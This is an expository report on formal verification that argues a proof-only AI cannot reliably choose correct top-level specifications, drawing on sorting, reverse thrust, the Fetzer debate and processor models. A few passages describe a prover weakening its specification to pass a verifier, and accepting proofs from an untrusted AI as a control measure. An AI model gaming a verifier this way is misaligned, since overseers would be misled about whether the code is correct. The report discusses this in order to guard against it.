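# Specification writing and the limits of proof-only AI in formal verification

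## What a machine-checked proof establishes, and the argument in outline

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program or a piece of hardware meets a precise description of what it should do. Unlike testing, which checks only some inputs, a proof covers every input the description allows. Researchers have verified an operating-system kernel (seL4) and a C compiler (CompCert) this way, but industry has mostly not adopted the method because the proofs took specialists a very long time to write. That may soon change. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that AI coding assistants have become fairly good at writing proofs, and he thinks the job could become fully automatic in the next few years. The hard part would then be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

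People discussing AI safety occasionally propose building a very capable AI that knows only mathematics and accepting only proofs from it. A machine can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, so even an untrusted AI might do useful work on software or on the safety of other AI systems. The objection is that someone still has to choose the theorems, and that choosing them well takes knowledge of the world, which an AI confined to mathematics lacks.

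### Specifications, implementations and proof assistants

A formal specification is a statement in a logical language of what a system must do. For a single function, it usually has two parts. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to write specifications, describes them as a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which characterizes the correct outputs. For a square-root function, the precondition might be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the output squared equals the input, to within a small error. The implementation, which is the code that runs, is correct with respect to the specification if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition.

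A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Each has a small core of code, called the kernel, which must accept a proof of a statement before that statement counts as a theorem. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead, and gives a procedure for checking them. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator checks the submitted proof against that file. If the check succeeds, according to Lean's page on the tool, the submission proves the same statement as the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms, and has passed the kernel's check.

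That guarantee is strong, but it covers only whether a theorem has a valid proof. The Lean manual treats the meaning of the theorem statement as a separate question. Its strictest procedure leaves that question to whoever wrote the trusted file, who may have made a mistake in it.

The trusted base is everything that a proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Some of it is logical machinery, such as the proof assistant's kernel, and some of it is physical. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, the code that starts the machine, and hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts. On the same page, the project acknowledges that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate them by other means.

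The specification is also part of the trusted base, which is easy to forget because it looks like part of the proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and no human reads either. A human does review each specification to judge whether it captures what its writers meant. The project then freezes the specification so that the agents cannot loosen it. Philipp acknowledges that "a wrong specification can be frozen."

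### Refinement

A large system's specification and code can look very different. Suppose an operating system's specification keeps the programs waiting to run in a list, while the C code keeps them in records scattered through memory, each with a pointer to the next. Comparing the two requires a rule for when memory represents a list. Here, memory represents the list if following the pointers from the first record gives the same programs in the same order. One then proves, for every operation, that if memory represents the list beforehand, it still does after the code and the specification have each performed the operation.

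Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) prove refinement in *seL4*. They treat the abstract specification and the code as machines that move from state to state, and define a relation R between the states of the code and the states of the specification. They then prove, for every operation, that if R links a code state s to an abstract state σ, and the code can move from s to s′, then the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ such that R links s′ to σ′. If R also holds at the start, it holds after every operation, so the code can do nothing that the specification does not allow.

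Refinement proofs can also be chained. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines a detailed design and that the design refines the abstract specification, so the C code refines the abstract specification. They agree with an imagined cynic who says that the code now has exactly the bugs of the specification. They write that the proof "does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects". But they argue that the abstract specification is about a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about, and that whole classes of bugs are gone.

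A machine-checked proof shows that the code does only what its specification permits. It does not check the specification itself, so a bad program can be proved correct if the specification permits too much.

### A sorting function, worked through

Take a function f that receives a list of whole numbers and returns a list. Here is a first attempt to specify that f sorts:

> For every list x, the list f(x) is in order.

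"In order" needs a definition. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter for users of Rocq, defines it with three rules. The empty list is in order. A list with one element is in order. A list that begins with a and then b is in order if a ≤ b and the list from b onwards is in order. By these rules, [1, 4, 4, 9] is in order and [3, 1, 2] is not.

Let f be the program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The proof that f meets the specification is short. For any x, f(x) is the empty list, which is in order by the opening rule. A proof assistant will accept this proof, and it should, because the theorem is true. The program is still useless, since it returns the empty list even when given [3, 1, 2].

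One might try to repair the specification by adding that the output must be as long as the input. University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a lecture slide, has a program that defeats this as well: a loop that writes 1, 2, 3 and so on into the array. Given [30, 10, 20], it leaves [1, 2, 3]. The order is right and so is the length, and the data are gone. The condition that works is that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that it has the same elements, each as many times as before, in a possibly different order:

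> For every list x, the list f(x) is in order and is a permutation of x.

The empty-list program fails this on [3, 1, 2], and the loop fails it on [30, 10, 20]. Insertion sort meets it by taking the elements one at a time and putting each in front of the first element that is at least as large. For whole numbers, the two conditions together allow only one output for each input, so every program that meets them gives the same answers, though the conditions don't limit how long a program takes.

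Mathematics provided part of the knowledge that something was missing from the earlier, order-only specification. A prover with no information about people could show that the empty-list program meets that specification and fails the later one. It could not prove that the first result is an objection to the specification. The order-only specification is consistent, and some programs satisfy it. It is wrong only because people who sort a list generally want to keep its items.

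The permutation condition can also be a mistake, since somebody who merges two mailing lists may want the duplicates removed. UT Austin's *specifications for a sorting program* explicitly depends on what people want too, since one item comes before another if it does so "in whatever order we have agreed we want to produce". When the items are records rather than bare numbers, ties also matter. The Washington slide mentions stable sorting, which leaves items with equal keys in the order in which they arrived. A clinic that sorts its patients by urgency probably wants this, so that equally urgent patients stay in order of arrival. A program that shuffled the ties would meet both conditions above but could put some patients behind equally urgent ones who arrived later.

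The example somewhat favours mathematics, because sorting is so standard that proof libraries contain its definition. An AI that had learned from those libraries would have met the permutation condition. It would know what "sorting" usually means, though not what the clinic needs. A proof can also show that two definitions agree. An exercise in the Software Foundations chapter, under the heading "Validating the Specification", is to prove that the neighbour-by-neighbour definition of "in order" agrees with one that compares any two positions in the list. That would catch a mistake in either definition, but not the missing permutation condition, since both definitions concern only order.

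*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that turn informal problems into specifications, calls a specification *faithful* if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal problem allows. The order-only version accepts too much, and the permutation version accepts too little for the person with the mailing lists. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which has language models repair real software with proofs, uses two attackers to look for such faults. One searches for a wrong implementation that still passes, such as the empty-list program. The other searches for a situation in which the specification and the original request conflict, and this search needs somebody, or something, that understands the request.

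### Top-level and intermediate specifications

The sorting theorem is a top-level specification, meaning the final theorem together with its definitions and assumptions. People rely on this specification and must read and judge it for themselves. A proof also contains many intermediate specifications, which fail very differently from top-level ones. These are the invariants (conditions that every operation preserves), lemmas and function contracts that the proof uses.

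Insertion sort needs a lemma about its inner step: if a list is in order, it is still in order after the program inserts a new element. If the prover leaves out the condition and claims that the result is always in order, no proof will pass the checker, because the claim is false. For example, inserting 2 into [3, 1] gives [2, 3, 1]. If the prover instead picks a lemma that is true but too weak, such as that insertion makes the list one element longer, the lemma can be proved, but the main proof fails because it requires a fact about order. Both mistakes can be found without checking anything outside the mathematics. No later step depends on the top-level specification, so a mistake there won't make a later step fail.

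Large proofs consist mostly of such inner statements. Klein and colleagues proved over 150 invariants for their kernel, and one of the simplest is that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. A statement that has to be trusted in one proof can also become an inner statement in a larger one. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) verified an application, its device drivers, a compiler and a processor as one mathematical object. If the compiler had been verified alone, the description of the processor's instructions would have had to be trusted. Here it is internal to the proof, and the proofs about the software and the processor both have to match it. If the people working on the two sides had made different assumptions, one of the proofs would have failed.

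AI systems can already write some intermediate specifications. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, reports that the AI supplied correct lower-level invariants that the human author had not stated. This is one author's experience, not a controlled measurement, but it is consistent with the argument that the rest of the proof checks such statements.

A top-level specification needs protection from the prover. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains language models by rewarding code that a verifier accepts, and compares each submission with a fixed copy of the specification because a weakened specification "verifies reliably". Without this check, a model could delete the permutation condition and return the empty list.

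### What "proof-only" restricts

In this report, a proof-only system is an AI that has learned only from mathematics, receives formal statements, and returns proofs or refutations. This definition restricts the system's training data, inputs and outputs, and discussions of the idea often conflate these three restrictions.

The restriction on training data limits what the system learns from. An AI trained only on mathematics has seen no text about clinics, aircraft or tax law. It could still receive a hospital's requirements document as an input, unless another restriction forbade it, but it might not understand the document.

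The restriction on inputs concerns what the system receives when somebody uses it. A general language model can take a bare formal statement as its only input, so the coding assistants Kleppmann has in mind could work under this restriction and still draw on everything they had learned from ordinary text.

If a system may return only proofs, and a checker discards any output that fails, the system has far fewer ways to mislead its users. This restriction on outputs is what makes proof-only AI attractive for safety. It does not limit what the system knows, so an AI could understand hospitals perfectly well and have no permitted way to mention them.

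The argument about specifications depends on the limits on training data and inputs, because they determine what the system can know. The limit on outputs adds a practical obstacle, since a system that may return only proofs cannot give the user a better specification even if it has one. One reader of *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a forum post in favour of such a system, found only one item on the list plausible, and objected that the user would first have to formalize what "helpful, harmless, and honest" means.

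### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument has five premises.

1. A proof is relative to a specification. It shows that an implementation meets the specification, given the trusted base, and leaves open whether the specification was the right one.
2. Useful specifications describe hardware, environment and intent: how the processor behaves, what surrounds the system, and what people want from it.
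3. These descriptions can be right or wrong about the world. That includes descriptions of intent, since what people want is a fact about people.
4. Getting them right takes evidence about the world.
5. A proof-only system lacks that evidence.

A proof-only system therefore cannot, on its own, reliably write correct and useful top-level specifications, or tell whether one it receives is correct. It might write a good one by luck. A person or another system with the evidence has to write or check the specification.

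The conclusion does not apply to intermediate specifications, which the proof itself tests, or to a general language model that happens to write proofs. It does not require the missing evidence to come from a human, or quantify the work that remains once the specification exists. Kleppmann thinks that writing a specification is vastly easier than writing the proof by hand, and he could be right even if all five premises are true.

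Premise 5 is the most open to dispute, because the definition of a proof-only AI keeps ordinary facts about the world out of its training data but not out of its inputs. A proof that a program runs safely on a certain processor requires a formal model of that processor, which people wrote to fit a real object. A good deal of mathematics also began as physics or bookkeeping. The premise holds only if a capable system could not gather enough evidence from these sources to meet the requirement in premise 4.

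## Requirements, domain assumptions and specifications

People usually order software because they want something to happen outside the computer. An airport wants planes to land safely, and a hospital wants patients to get the right dose. Software can only read inputs and set outputs, so whether it achieves these goals depends on how everything around the computer behaves. A proof can cover that behavior only if someone has described it.

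### The world and the machine

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two software researchers, worked out how these descriptions fit together. Jackson set out the basic distinction in *The World and the Machine* (1995), and the two of them developed it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students that draws on the 1997 paper, defines the environment as the portion of the real world that is relevant to a project. The machine is the computer system that the project will build and connect to that environment. Jackson and Zave then distinguish three kinds of statement:

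- The requirement, R, describes how people want the environment to be once the machine is running.
- The domain assumptions, W, describe how the environment behaves whatever the software does.
- The specification, S, describes how the machine must behave, and mentions only things that the machine can sense or control.

The three fit together if W and S entail R:

> In every situation in which W and S both hold, R holds as well.

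In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach this to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. According to Zave, the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully.

The specification, S, is narrower than a top-level specification. Programmers can prove that their code satisfies S, but people rely on the requirements, R. If a proof extends to R, the top-level specification also includes R and the domain assumptions, W.

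W can be true or false of the world, and the machine either behaves as S requires or doesn't. R expresses a wish, so it isn't false merely because the world falls short of it, but it can misstate what people want. Only the entailment is purely logical. A proof-only system could check it completely, and could also check that W and S don't contradict each other. If they did, the theorem would be vacuous, because contradictory assumptions entail everything.

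The letters in such a theorem also need meanings. The Waterloo glossary defines a "designation" as an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment, such as "T means that the wheels are turning". Designations are never part of the proof, so every step would remain valid if the same letters referred to the parts of a garage door.

### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

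A standard example concerns a jet's reverse thrust, which directs the engines' thrust forwards to slow the plane after it touches down. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the software should allow it only on the runway. But the software can't observe the runway. It receives pulses from sensors on the wheels. Four statements describe any given moment:

- M: the plane is moving along the runway.
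- T: the wheels are turning.
- P: the sensors are sending pulses.
- E: the software enables reverse thrust.

With "↔" for "if and only if", the three descriptions are:

> R: E ↔ M
>
> W: P ↔ T, and T ↔ M
>
> S: E ↔ P

S and W together entail R. By S, E is true exactly when P is. By the first half of W, P is true exactly when T is, and by the second half, T is true exactly when M is. So E is true exactly when M is, which is R.

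On a very wet runway, a plane's tyres can ride on a film of water, called aquaplaning, and the wheels may not turn. A plane that bounces on landing has the opposite problem, because it is briefly back in the air with its wheels still turning.

| Situation | M | T | P | E | Does R hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | true | true | true | true | yes |
| Aquaplaning | true | false | false | false | no |
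| Bounce | false | true | true | true | no |

In all three rows, the sensors work and the software does what S requires. The theorem remains true, since it guarantees R only where W holds. The fault is in the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. Checking the proof again or comparing the code with S would not reveal it. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson describes such failures, in which the hardware performs correctly and the software meets its specification but the results may be disastrous. He lists faulty reasoning about the environment among the causes.

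The repair also requires knowledge of planes and runways. An engineer could make the software accept weaker evidence of a landing, which would help the aquaplaning plane but make it easier to enable reverse thrust in the air. To choose between these risks, the engineer has to know how planes bounce, how runways drain, and how bad each outcome would be.

The example resembles a real accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* records that 2 of the 70 people aboard died. The plane touched down very lightly, and its left landing-gear leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing. This delayed both the reversers and the spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift. The assumption that failed was about weight on the landing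 gear, whereas the one in the textbook example is about turning wheels.

The delay was only one factor, since the crew also did not know that the runway drained badly or that the wind had changed. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, went through the official report to quantify the landing, because he thought that nobody could otherwise judge whether the computer's behaviour mattered. The accident shows that a test for whether a plane has landed can fail during a landing, but it doesn't show that a better test would have saved the plane.

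### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

Ten years before Jackson's paper, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar point about nuclear weapons. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960 because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. People dismissed the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The designers had assumed that only missiles would produce such echoes, so in Jackson and Zave's terms, their W was false. Smith argues that even with a full formal specification and a proof, there would have been no reason to expect the designers to think of the moon.

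Smith's explanation is that a computer deals with the world through a model, which keeps some details and leaves out others. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, and program verification grew out of it. But he says there is no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. A correctness proof shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible, so he wants to call it a proof of "relative consistency". He grants that the work is useful, because people find many mistakes while trying to write the proof.

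Smith's refrigerator example shows how hard it is to complete W and R. A company orders refrigerators from a supplier and specifies the temperature, power, cost and volume. A cold plastic bag might meet this specification, and so might a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door. The specification is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will miss its temperature range if a customer unplugs it or runs a toaster inside. Buyers normally leave this to common sense. An AI that knew only mathematics could derive consequences from the written list, but it would have no reason to consider that someone might run a toaster inside.

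Peter Ladkin, who studies computer-related accidents, thought Smith had overstated his case. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), he objects to the idea that abstraction always does "violence" to its subject. A scale model of a plane is a separate object that may differ from the real one in ways that matter. But someone who counts five oranges in a bowl has ignored their colour and taste without saying anything false about them. He also points out that almost everyone in software engineering already accepts that a proof doesn't guarantee that a program does what people intend.

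Ladkin seems right about abstraction, and Smith's argument doesn't need the stronger claim. An assumption can be exactly true and still require evidence, just as someone has to look in a bowl to know that it holds exactly five oranges.

The philosopher James Fetzer went much further than Smith. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that deduction can verify algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not programs, because they have physical effects when a computer runs them. He concluded that completely reliable verification of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". He criticized, among others, the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text.

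Many computer scientists were furious. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter with ten signatures, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field had ever promised absolute guarantees about physical hardware. In a response printed with the letter, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive. He also denied thinking that verification was useless. By then, the two sides disagreed more about what verifiers had claimed than about what a proof could do. Nancy Leveson, one of the signatories, later took nearly the same position as Smith, writing in a column quoted by egdaylight that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

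The logician Jon Barwise gave the clearest account of the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which treats program verification as ordinary applied mathematics. A mathematician proves a theorem about a model, and the theorem applies to the physical thing to the extent that the model fits it. People usually can't prove the fit mathematically, but they can have good evidence for it. Barwise thinks both sides were prone to what he calls the Fallacy of Identification, which is forgetting that a model is different from the thing it models. He argues that Fetzer avoided this mistake about computers but made it about proofs, by treating the logician's formal model of a proof as the proof itself.

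Barwise also thought that models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics, because people design computers and know how they work. He worried more about everything around the computers. A proof of program correctness concerns whether the program carries out the intended algorithm. Computer system correctness, as he defines it, concerns whether the system does its real-world task, so it also requires a model of the environment and the users.

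A misquotation in Barwise's article bears on this point. The mathematician Richard Dudley noticed that Barwise had left the words "in any given environment" out of Hoare's sentence about the consequences of executing a program. Barwise admitted that he had copied the quotation from Fetzer, but replied that the missing words were ambiguous, because they could refer to the physical surroundings or to a mathematical description of them. He said that Fetzer's argument rules out a proof about the physical surroundings, but that a proof about the mathematical description is possible and is as useful as the description is accurate.

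The claim that proofs can tell us nothing about physical machines is too strong. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replies that if this were true of programs, it would also be true of bridges and planetary orbits, and people successfully use mathematics on both. He adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He reports that the developers of the verified seL4 kernel still test it, partly to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

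In *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post, Ladkin (2019) gives a quicker refutation of the strong claim that nobody can prove anything about a physical program. Every real program on every real computer meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. But this specification permits every possible behaviour, including a crash, so the proof is useless to a user.

The argument about proof-only AI needs only the weaker claim that proofs apply to physical machines only through a model, and that someone needs evidence that the model fits. Smith, Barwise, Paulson and Leveson all accept something like this, and Fetzer's relative verification amounts to nearly the same claim.

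### How much of the world a specification needs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended program verification against Fetzer but thought its specifications needed clarifying. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of language between telling somebody to do something and getting them to do it. His example is a program that controls landings at an airport. It can detect, for example, requests to land and whether a plane has cleared the runway, and it can tell pilots to land, slow down or follow another plane.

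An *illocutionary* specification, in McCarthy's terms, relates the program's inputs, outputs and internal data, such as a requirement that the program clear a plane to land only after the previous plane has left the runway. Whether a program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The *perlocutionary* specification is that the planes land safely. Safe landing depends on the sensors, the radio, the obedience of the pilots, the condition of the planes, and the absence of planes that aren't using the system. McCarthy writes that a theory of the world may let us prove that a program meeting the illocutionary specification will also meet the perlocutionary one. His scheme closely matches Jackson and Zave's S, W and R, and predates it by several years.

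McCarthy's two categories leave room for many cases in between. Here are five properties, ordered by how much one has to know about the world to write them down correctly:

| Property | Example | Knowledge needed beyond mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical function | The program returns the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. | Almost none |
| Memory safety | The program never reads or writes memory that it has no right to use. | The rules of the programming language |
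| An operating-system interface | A program can go on reading an open file after another program deletes it. | The conventions that users and existing programs rely on |
| A physical controller | Reverse thrust is available exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. | Sensors, tyres, water and aircraft |
| An effect on people | The planes that the control program guides land safely. | All of the above, and how pilots behave |

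The top two rows are a problem for the premise that useful specifications describe hardware, environment and intent. The definition of a greatest common divisor is complete without any of these, and many programs need to compute one. Memory safety is more important in practice, because attackers often exploit memory errors to take over computers. People learned this from experience, but they do not have to relearn it for each program, because the same definition applies to a web browser and a medical device. A proof-only system given the definition of a programming language could therefore do valuable work on programs whose purpose it did not understand. The premise is false if it means that every useful specification needs new knowledge of the world.

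But these properties are useful partly because they leave out the program's purpose, which means a memory-safe program can still give a patient ten times the right dose.

For the operating-system interface, the missing knowledge is mostly about convention. Unix systems let a program keep reading an open file after someone deletes it, while Windows normally blocks the deletion. Both rules are consistent, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. The developer of a new system has to find out which rule existing programs rely on.

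Controllers for physical systems depend on facts that someone has to measure. In Smith's example of a system that administers drugs, the designers might model the rate of absorption as proportional to a patient's weight or body surface area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex. A proof could go through with any of these formulas, but only evidence from patients can show which is close enough to the truth. Smith allows that some areas are easier, and mentions warehouse inventories and the flight paths of planes approaching an airport as relatively orderly.

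Effects on people are the hardest to specify. Barwise writes that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user. He says a good model of a user might need to include her beliefs about the program, what she is likely to want, and whether she can use a mouse quickly and accurately.

The order depends on what the statement includes. Applying any of these theorems to a running computer also requires a model of the hardware, even for the greatest common divisor. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle separates the mathematical question from the hardware one by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what executes on a device.

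### Proving it for every environment

If the trouble comes from false assumptions about the environment, one could try to avoid W. A very capable prover could perhaps show that the software works in every possible environment, so nobody would have to know which one is real.

Some properties should be proved for everything the environment might do. An operating-system kernel, for example, should protect its own memory whatever programs people run on it, including malicious ones. A theorem about all possible programs is much better here than one that assumes they behave well, because an attacker would look for a program that breaks the assumption. The same goes for software that reads messages from the internet. In these cases, the prover's power replaces knowledge of the world, because nobody has to predict what the attacker will send.

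If W is empty, S has to entail R by itself, which it cannot do for the plane. S may mention only P and E, the pulses and the software's decision, so it puts no limit on M. For any behaviour that S permits, there is a possible environment in which M has the opposite truth value to E at some moment. R requires E and M to agree, so it fails there. Therefore no specification that the software can meet will guarantee R in every environment, however good the prover is.

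The prover could still show, for every environment, that the software enables reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrive. But this is just S again, which describes the software's signals and not whether the aircraft is on the runway. Smith likewise warned that designers who specify a system only in terms of its internal actions end up proving that it will "raise this line level 3 volts", when what matters is that it launches a missile only if the attack is real.

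Another option is to restore W as a condition and prove that R holds in every environment where the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. Ladkin recommends this form for systems that involve people, where one would prove that the whole system behaves as it should if the operator does what the operator's own specification requires. He points out that researchers have formally specified parts of the A320's flight-crew manual, so the human role need not be vague. Such a theorem is rigorous and covers every environment, but relying on it at a particular airport requires knowing whether the condition holds there, which takes the same evidence as before.

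Given S and R from the braking example, a prover can work out the weakest assumption about the environment that makes the entailment valid. This is P ↔ M, meaning that the sensors send pulses exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. It is weaker than the original W because it leaves out the wheels. If the engineers found another sensor that satisfied it, they could keep the same software and proof. A proof-only system could therefore reduce a long list of assumptions to the one that matters to the result, but it couldn't determine whether that assumption holds, because that depends on what happens to a tyre at high speed on a wet runway.

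In the braking example, "every environment" also covers only the possible combinations of truth values for M, T and P. None of these combinations describes a processor that overheats, or an electrical fault that changes E after the software has set it. The theorem can cover such events only after someone who knows they happen adds them to the model.

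## Models of the hardware

A hardware model is a formal description of how a processor, its memory and its devices behave. If Barwise was right that models of computers are better than most, a hardware model should be one of the easiest parts of W to get right.

### What a hardware model contains

A model of a processor has a state and a rule for moving to the next state. The state includes the contents of memory and of the registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. At each step, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the state as the instruction requires.

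*ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) presents several such models in Sail, a language for describing processors. In its model of RISC-V, an open processor architecture, a single load instruction can involve several operations. The processor adds a constant to the number in a register to get an address. It then looks up the address in the page tables, which the operating system uses to map each program's addresses to physical memory and to record what the program may read or write. If the lookup fails, the processor interrupts the program and hands control to the operating system. If it succeeds, the processor reads one, two, four or eight bytes and puts them in a register.

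How much a hardware model has to cover depends on the software being verified. A proof about a compiler needs only the instructions that the compiler can produce. A proof about an operating-system kernel also needs page tables, privilege levels, timer and device interrupts, and the system registers that control all of these. When several processors share memory, the model needs rules for when one processor's writes become visible to the others. Many models leave out caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data, because a cache is supposed to change only a program's speed.

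Armstrong and colleagues made their models complete enough to boot real operating systems. The RISC-V model is about 5,000 lines long, and the public model of Arm's 64-bit architecture is about 23,000.

### From Arm's manuals to a model

Nearly all phones use processors that follow Arm's architecture. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at Arm to turn its manuals into a specification that a computer can run. The manuals for its application processors and microcontrollers came to over 6,000 pages, with 1,570 instruction encodings and more than 50,000 lines of pseudocode, which is code written for people to read.

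Reid's group changed about 12% of those lines to fix syntax and type errors, few of which would have confused a human reader. Missing code was harder to deal with. In some places, there was only a comment where code should have been. There was no pseudocode for the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing an instruction, so the group had to reconstruct it from sentences scattered through the manual.

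They then ran the specification on the tests that Arm uses for its processors. The 64-bit tests alone had over 11,000 programs and 2.5 billion instructions. The microcontroller specification passed every test they ran. The application-processor specification passed all but 1% of the memory tests and 2% of the tests that switch between 32-bit and 64-bit modes. These figures exclude tests of debugging and of multiple processors, which make up almost half of the suite. They also compared the specification with the designs of five unreleased processors, using a tool that searches for any disagreement within a limited number of steps.

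One failed test revealed that the English text and the pseudocode contradicted each other. Arm's simulator followed the English. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but someone had changed it to match the simulator. Reid's group asked the architects, who said the pseudocode was right, and Arm corrected the text, the test and the simulator. A proof-only system could have found this contradiction but not resolved it, because the answer depended on what the architects had meant.

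ARM Research (2016), a set of slides about the project, describes Arm's specification as "correct by definition" but also raises the question of whether it matches the behaviour of all Arm processors. Both points matter for software verification because, if a chip and the specification disagree, the chip is officially at fault but the software still has to run on it.

Arm released large parts of the specification in machine-readable form in 2017, and Armstrong and colleagues translated it into Sail. They ran 15,400 of Arm's tests on a fuller, unpublished version and found 24 that passed on Arm's original but failed on their translation. The same model could start a 2016 version of Linux but had trouble with newer ones, apparently because a page fault that should have happened did not. Passing more than 99% of the tests therefore did not rule out a fault that real software would trigger. Armstrong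 and colleagues had not fully diagnosed the problem when they published.

Proof also helps find errors in these models. Armstrong and colleagues wrote a simpler description of how Arm processors translate addresses and proved that it agrees with the full model under seven conditions, including that debugging is off. In the process, they found a missing reversal of byte order and several places where Arm's own code might use a variable before giving it a value. Arm confirmed these errors. Later work on xv6, a small teaching operating system, exposed an error in a RISC-V model. A proof-only system could do much of this checking, and would be best at finding faults that appear as conflicts between two formal descriptions.

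### When the manual is wrong about the chip

A group at Cambridge and INRIA had a worse problem with x86, the architecture of Intel's and AMD's main processors. They wanted to know what happens when two processors share memory. Suppose x and y are memory locations that both start at 0. Processor A writes 1 to x and then reads y, while processor B writes 1 to y and then reads x. If all four operations happened in a single order, the processor that wrote second would read 1. But on real x86 machines, both can read 0.

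This happens because each processor puts its writes in a queue, called a store buffer, and carries on without waiting for them to reach memory, so A and B can both read memory while their writes are still in their buffers.

The group first formalized the rules in the manufacturers' manuals, in a model called x86-CC. Owens, Sarkar and Sewell, in *A Better x86 Memory Model*, explain that this model turned out to forbid something that actual processors do. In the example that exposed the problem, A writes 1 to x, then reads x, then reads y. Meanwhile, B writes 2 to y and then 2 to x. The following can happen on an Intel Core 2 Duo:

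| Event | x in memory | y in memory |
|---|---|---|
| B puts its write of 2 to y in its buffer | 0 | 0 |
| A puts its write of 1 to x in its buffer | 0 | 0 |
| A reads x from its own buffer and gets 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A reads y from memory and gets 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B buffers its write of 2 to x, and both of B's writes reach memory | 2 | 2 |
| A's write reaches memory | 1 | 2 |

This result was impossible under Intel's published principles. They said that all writes to x have a single order. Since x ended up as 1, B's write of 2 to x must have come before A's write, and B wrote to y even earlier. A read y after writing to x, so it should have got 2. This reasoning is valid, but the principles did not describe the chip correctly.

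The manuals also permitted behaviour that nobody had observed. Under the 2007 rules, two processors could see writes by two others in opposite orders. *x86-TSO*, by Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, reports that some implementations of Java apparently relied on this never happening. The manufacturers later revised their manuals to forbid it.

The replacement model, x86-TSO, gives each processor a first-in, first-out store buffer in front of one shared memory. A processor that reads a location gets its own most recent buffered write to that location, or the value in memory if it has none. A buffered write can reach memory at any time unless another processor holds a global lock. Since formalizing the manuals had failed, the group based these rules on the manufacturers' examples, tests of real processors, the needs of programmers and what it knew of the manufacturers' intentions.

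x86-CC and x86-TSO are both precise mathematical models from which one can prove theorems. A proof-only system that received x86-CC could have proved that the result in the table never occurs. To learn that this was the wrong model, someone had to run a program on a chip.

### seL4's assumptions

Some of seL4's listed assumptions concern code that the proofs don't cover. This includes the kernel's assembly code, which handles entry to and exit from the kernel and some direct access to hardware. It also includes about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, because the proofs begin only once the kernel is in memory in a consistent initial state.

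The proofs also leave out the management of caches and the translation lookaside buffer, which stores recent page-table lookups. If the kernel changes a page table but leaves an old entry in this buffer, the processor may keep using the old address. The proofs assume that the assembly code prevents such problems and that caches and stored lookups do not affect the kernel's behaviour.

Page tables create a subtler problem, because they can also affect how the kernel accesses memory. In the proof's model, memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. To justify this assumption, the project listed conditions the kernel has to meet and proved that it meets them. The proof checker can't determine whether the list is complete, and on this point the project tells readers that "you have to trust us". The list could be missing a condition, just as the specification in the sorting example was missing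 the permutation condition.

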